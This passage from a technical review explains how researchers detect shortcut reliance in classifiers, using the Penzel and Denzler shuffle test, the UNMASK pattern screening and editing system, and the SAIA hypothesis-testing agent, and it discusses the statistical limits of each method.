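However, random jitter also produces large absolute slopes. To distinguish it from systematic change, Penzel and Denzler shuffle the scores along the series 10,000 times and recompute the average each time. If the scores are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the average step is 0.2. In the shuffled order 0.5, 0.1, 0.9, 0.3, 0.7, it is 0.55. A systematic response is usually much smoother than its shuffled versions, whereas pure noise is usually about as smooth as its shuffled versions. The test also detects a regular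 zigzag, which is rougher than most of its shuffled versions.

As with the impact score, tiny effects can be statistically significant, because the edited images change gradually and so do the scores of almost any classifier. In one case, an average step of 0.00004 was significant at the 0.01 level.

### Fur colour and backgrounds

In their first experiment, Penzel and Denzler trained three networks to tell cats from dogs. The first learned from animals of all colours, the second from dark cats and light dogs, and the third from dark dogs and light cats. The first network was about 90% accurate on every test set. The other two reached 93% to 94% on animals coloured like those in their training data, but only 46% to 48% when the colours were reversed.

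They then edited the fur colour and the background brightness in ten photographs of light dogs and ten of dark cats. They also ran label-conditioned tests of both properties on the unedited test photographs. The table shows the average step for each group of ten photographs, dogs first, and the majority vote of three tests.

| Training data | Fur, average step | Fur, vote | Background, average step | Background, vote |
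|---|---|---|---|---|
| All colours | 0.0060, 0.0064 | Used | 0.0029, 0.0008 | Not used |
| Dark cats, light dogs | 0.0086, 0.0121 | Used | 0.0002, 0.00004 | Used |
| Dark dogs, light cats | 0.0089, 0.0108 | Used | 0.0019, 0.0019 | Used |

Changing the fur colour reversed the average prediction of the second and third networks but not the first. The average step alone would not have made this difference obvious, because the first network also responded noticeably to fur colour. Changing the background did not reverse the average prediction of any network.

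The edits and the tests gave conflicting results for the background. The tests flagged it for the second network, which responded least to the edits, but not for the first, which responded much more. Exposure could explain this. An overexposed photograph has both lighter fur and a lighter background, so the scores of a network that uses fur brightness will also vary with the background. Among the individual tests, CMIknn flagged both properties for all three networks and cHSIC flagged neither for any of them, so partial correlation determined the majority result every time.

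The program used to edit the backgrounds sometimes changed the animal instead, or replaced it with a different animal. Penzel and Denzler therefore used a formula to darken or brighten the edges of the photographs, though this can still affect the animal. They recommend inspecting edited images by eye.

### Single images, pasted patches and a turntable

A classifier's response to the same edit can differ greatly between images. Penzel and Denzler trained eight kinds of network to separate younger from older faces. After every round of training, they tested how each network responded when they turned one young person's hair grey. For the network DenseNet121, the average step in the response was 0.032 if it had first been trained on everyday photographs and 0.003 if it had started from random weights. The edit reversed the first version's prediction in 86 of 101 checks and the second's in 5.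 But hardly any network responded to the same edit on another young person. Penzel and Denzler suspect that makeup, which often goes with the label "young" in this data, mattered more for that face.

In another experiment, they gradually blended coloured patches into ten images of melanomas, using five patches for each. Networks trained on data in which half of the benign moles had patches responded strongly, with average steps of 0.002 to 0.005, compared with 0.0006 or less for the corresponding networks trained without patches. Since both groups were tested on the same edited images, the difference is good evidence of a learned shortcut, as were the earlier results with pasted patches.

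In the last experiment, instead of using an editing program, Penzel and Denzler photographed a toy elephant, giraffe and stegosaurus on a turntable and measured how well CLIP recognised each one. CLIP recognised the animals best when they stood sideways and worst when they faced towards or away from the camera. Real photographs avoid the artefacts of generated images, but most properties are harder to change physically than the direction a toy faces.

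### Screening text patterns before editing them

The methods so far require someone to name the property. *UNMASK*, published in August 2026, describes a system that proposes possible shortcuts in text classifiers by itself, screens them on existing data and then edits texts to check them. Its main example is natural language inference, in which a classifier reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). In the training data, words such as "never" in the second sentence are associated with contradiction, so a classifier might predict contradiction from those words without comparing the sentences.

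A language model reads examples without their labels and suggests surface patterns, each as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text. The system collected 625 suggestions from 5,000 sentence pairs. It removed duplicates and faulty code, then kept the ten patterns that predicted a label in each of two separate parts of the data.

The system screens patterns using counter-examples. For a pattern associated with contradiction, it takes sentence pairs whose true label is not contradiction and compares how often the classifier wrongly predicts contradiction with and without the pattern. It then uses a one-sided test at the 0.01 level to check whether this error rate is higher with the pattern.

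This is a coarser version of the label-conditioned test, because "not contradiction" combines entailment and neutral. Suppose a classifier ignores negation but wrongly labels 10% of neutral pairs and 2% of entailed pairs as contradictions. Suppose also that 70% of the non-contradictions with negation are neutral, compared with 40% of those without it. The classifier would then predict contradiction for 7.6% of the first group and 5.2% of the second. With enough data, negation would pass the screening even though the classifier does not use it.

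For each pattern that passes, a language model rewrites texts to remove the pattern without changing their true label. Code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks the label. The system counts a pattern as used if removing it lowers the probability of the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average, with a p-value below 0.01.

The table compares the two stages. BERT and RoBERTa are widely used language models. The other tasks are recognising toxic online comments and judging whether film reviews are positive.

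| Task and classifier | Passed screening | Confirmed by editing |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, BERT | 10 | 9 |
| Sentence pairs, RoBERTa | 10 | 6 |
| Toxic comments, BERT | 10 | 10 |
| Toxic comments, RoBERTa | 10 | 10 |
| Long film reviews, BERT | 8 | 0 |

Editing failed to confirm 13 of the 48 results. The system does not edit patterns that fail the screening, so this design cannot show whether editing would have revealed a dependence on any of them.

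### Which stage was wrong?

On sentence pairs, the pattern that failed the test for both networks was "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second. *UNMASK* treats it as a pattern that neither network uses. But removing it lowered the probability of contradiction by an average of 7.4 points, almost as much as the 7.9 points for negation words, which passed. The two tests differed in the number of usable examples, with 27 for this pattern and 421 for negation words. The result for BERT is compatible with effects from about −17 to +2 points, a range that includes the largest confirmed effect. With 27 examples, the test would detect an effect of the observed size only about 15% of the time at the 0.01 level.

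The evidence that RoBERTa does not rely on the other three patterns that failed is stronger, because their estimated effects were below 3 points. One of these patterns combines "there", "is" or a similar word with a later "no" or "none", and its p-value was 0.91 with 78 examples. Removing the same pattern had a clear effect on BERT, which was trained on the same data.

For the film reviews, the patterns were words such as "terrible" and "superb", and removing them changed the probabilities by only 0.67 points on average. For five usable patterns from a collection of shorter reviews, the average change was 0.26 points, and editing confirmed none of them. *UNMASK* presents this as the expected result, because sentiment words are part of what the task measures. These small changes do not show that the classifier ignores the words, because the edits had to preserve each review's sentiment, so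 other words could carry the same information. A classifier that reads both "terrible" and its replacement relies on both, by the definition of reliance used here.

Editing can also overstate a dependence if the edit changes the true label, because the classifier may be responding correctly to that change. A human reviewer judged that, on a strict reading, the true label had changed in five of 50 edited sentence pairs, for example when "never" became "rarely". On a more lenient reading, all 50 pairs kept their labels. Suppose that each of the five edits turned a contradiction into a neutral pair, and that the classifier correctly lowered the probability of contradiction by 80 percentage points. Those five edits alone would lower the average across the 50 pairs by 8 points, as much as several of the confirmed effects.

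Label drift is less likely to explain the results for toxic comments, where the effects ranged from about 24 to 67 points and 49 of 50 edits preserved the label. But the system often removed several patterns from a comment at once, so these effects overstate what each pattern contributes. When it removed one pattern at a time, exclamations no longer had a significant effect on BERT (p = 0.068).

Corrections based on the confirmed patterns improved the classifiers. On HANS, a test set in which shared words are misleading, the best correction raised BERT's accuracy from 52.4% to 65.0% and RoBERTa's from 74.5% to 78.6%. For toxic comments, BERT's accuracy on its worst group rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, similar to the 70.1% that an earlier study achieved with groups labelled by people. A similar correction for the unconfirmed film-review patterns barely changed accuracy, which went from 92.1% to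 91.9%.

### An agent that tests visual hypotheses

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) presents SAIA, a system that automates the search for images. SAIA uses a language model that can also read images. It examines images the classifier scores highly, proposes what they have in common, and generates or edits images to test the proposal. For example, it might propose that a vase detector relies on flowers.

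Once SAIA reaches a conclusion, it generates ten images that should score high and ten that should score low, such as vases with and without flowers. If the scores do not separate clearly, it revises the hypothesis and runs more experiments, usually for two to four rounds and at most ten. SAIA generates the two sets from separate descriptions instead of editing the same picture, so they can differ in other ways, such as the size of the vase.

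To test SAIA, Li and colleagues built 130 models, each designed to rely on a known attribute. Each model combines an object detector with a second network that detects the attribute. It returns the detector's full score if both the object and the attribute are present, a reduced score if only the object is present, and a low random score if the object is missing. The models cover 18 kinds of reliance, including reliance on colour, material, background, and the age or gender of a person with the object.

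It is clearer whether these models rely on a property than it is for most trained networks, but the answer is only as exact as the second network. If that network recognises a beach partly by the sky, the model relies on the sky too. The sharp difference between full and reduced scores may also make reliance easier to find than in an ordinary classifier, where many properties have small effects.

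Li and colleagues measured how often SAIA's descriptions correctly predicted whether a new image would score high or low. This accuracy generally improved with each round and exceeded that of three simpler methods. It was lower when the reliance was weak, and for unusual associations, such as an apron detector that gives higher scores when the wearer is a man. In a separate comparison, a language model chose which of two descriptions was closer to the true one. When the reliance was strong, it chose SAIA's description over each simpler method's 59% to 62% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. One of the simpler methods only describes the highest-scoring images, so in this comparison experimenting was modestly better than observation alone.

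SAIA has no separate screening stage, so one cannot compare screening verdicts with the results of its edits. It was also tested on ten further models, each with two built-in attributes. SAIA found both attributes in four of the five models that required both for a full score, but in only one of the five where either was enough, probably because it stopped searching after finding the first. A version without the self-checking rounds never found both. Li and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, so a current model might do better.

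They also applied SAIA to two networks with no deliberately built-in reliance. SAIA concluded that CLIP recognises teachers partly by classrooms and scientists by traditional laboratories. YOLOv8, an object detector tested on driving scenes, appeared to rely on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. In the examples they show, generated images with these attributes scored higher than images without them. Adding a crosswalk to photographs of pedestrians and leaving everything else unchanged could show how much the crosswalk itself contributes.
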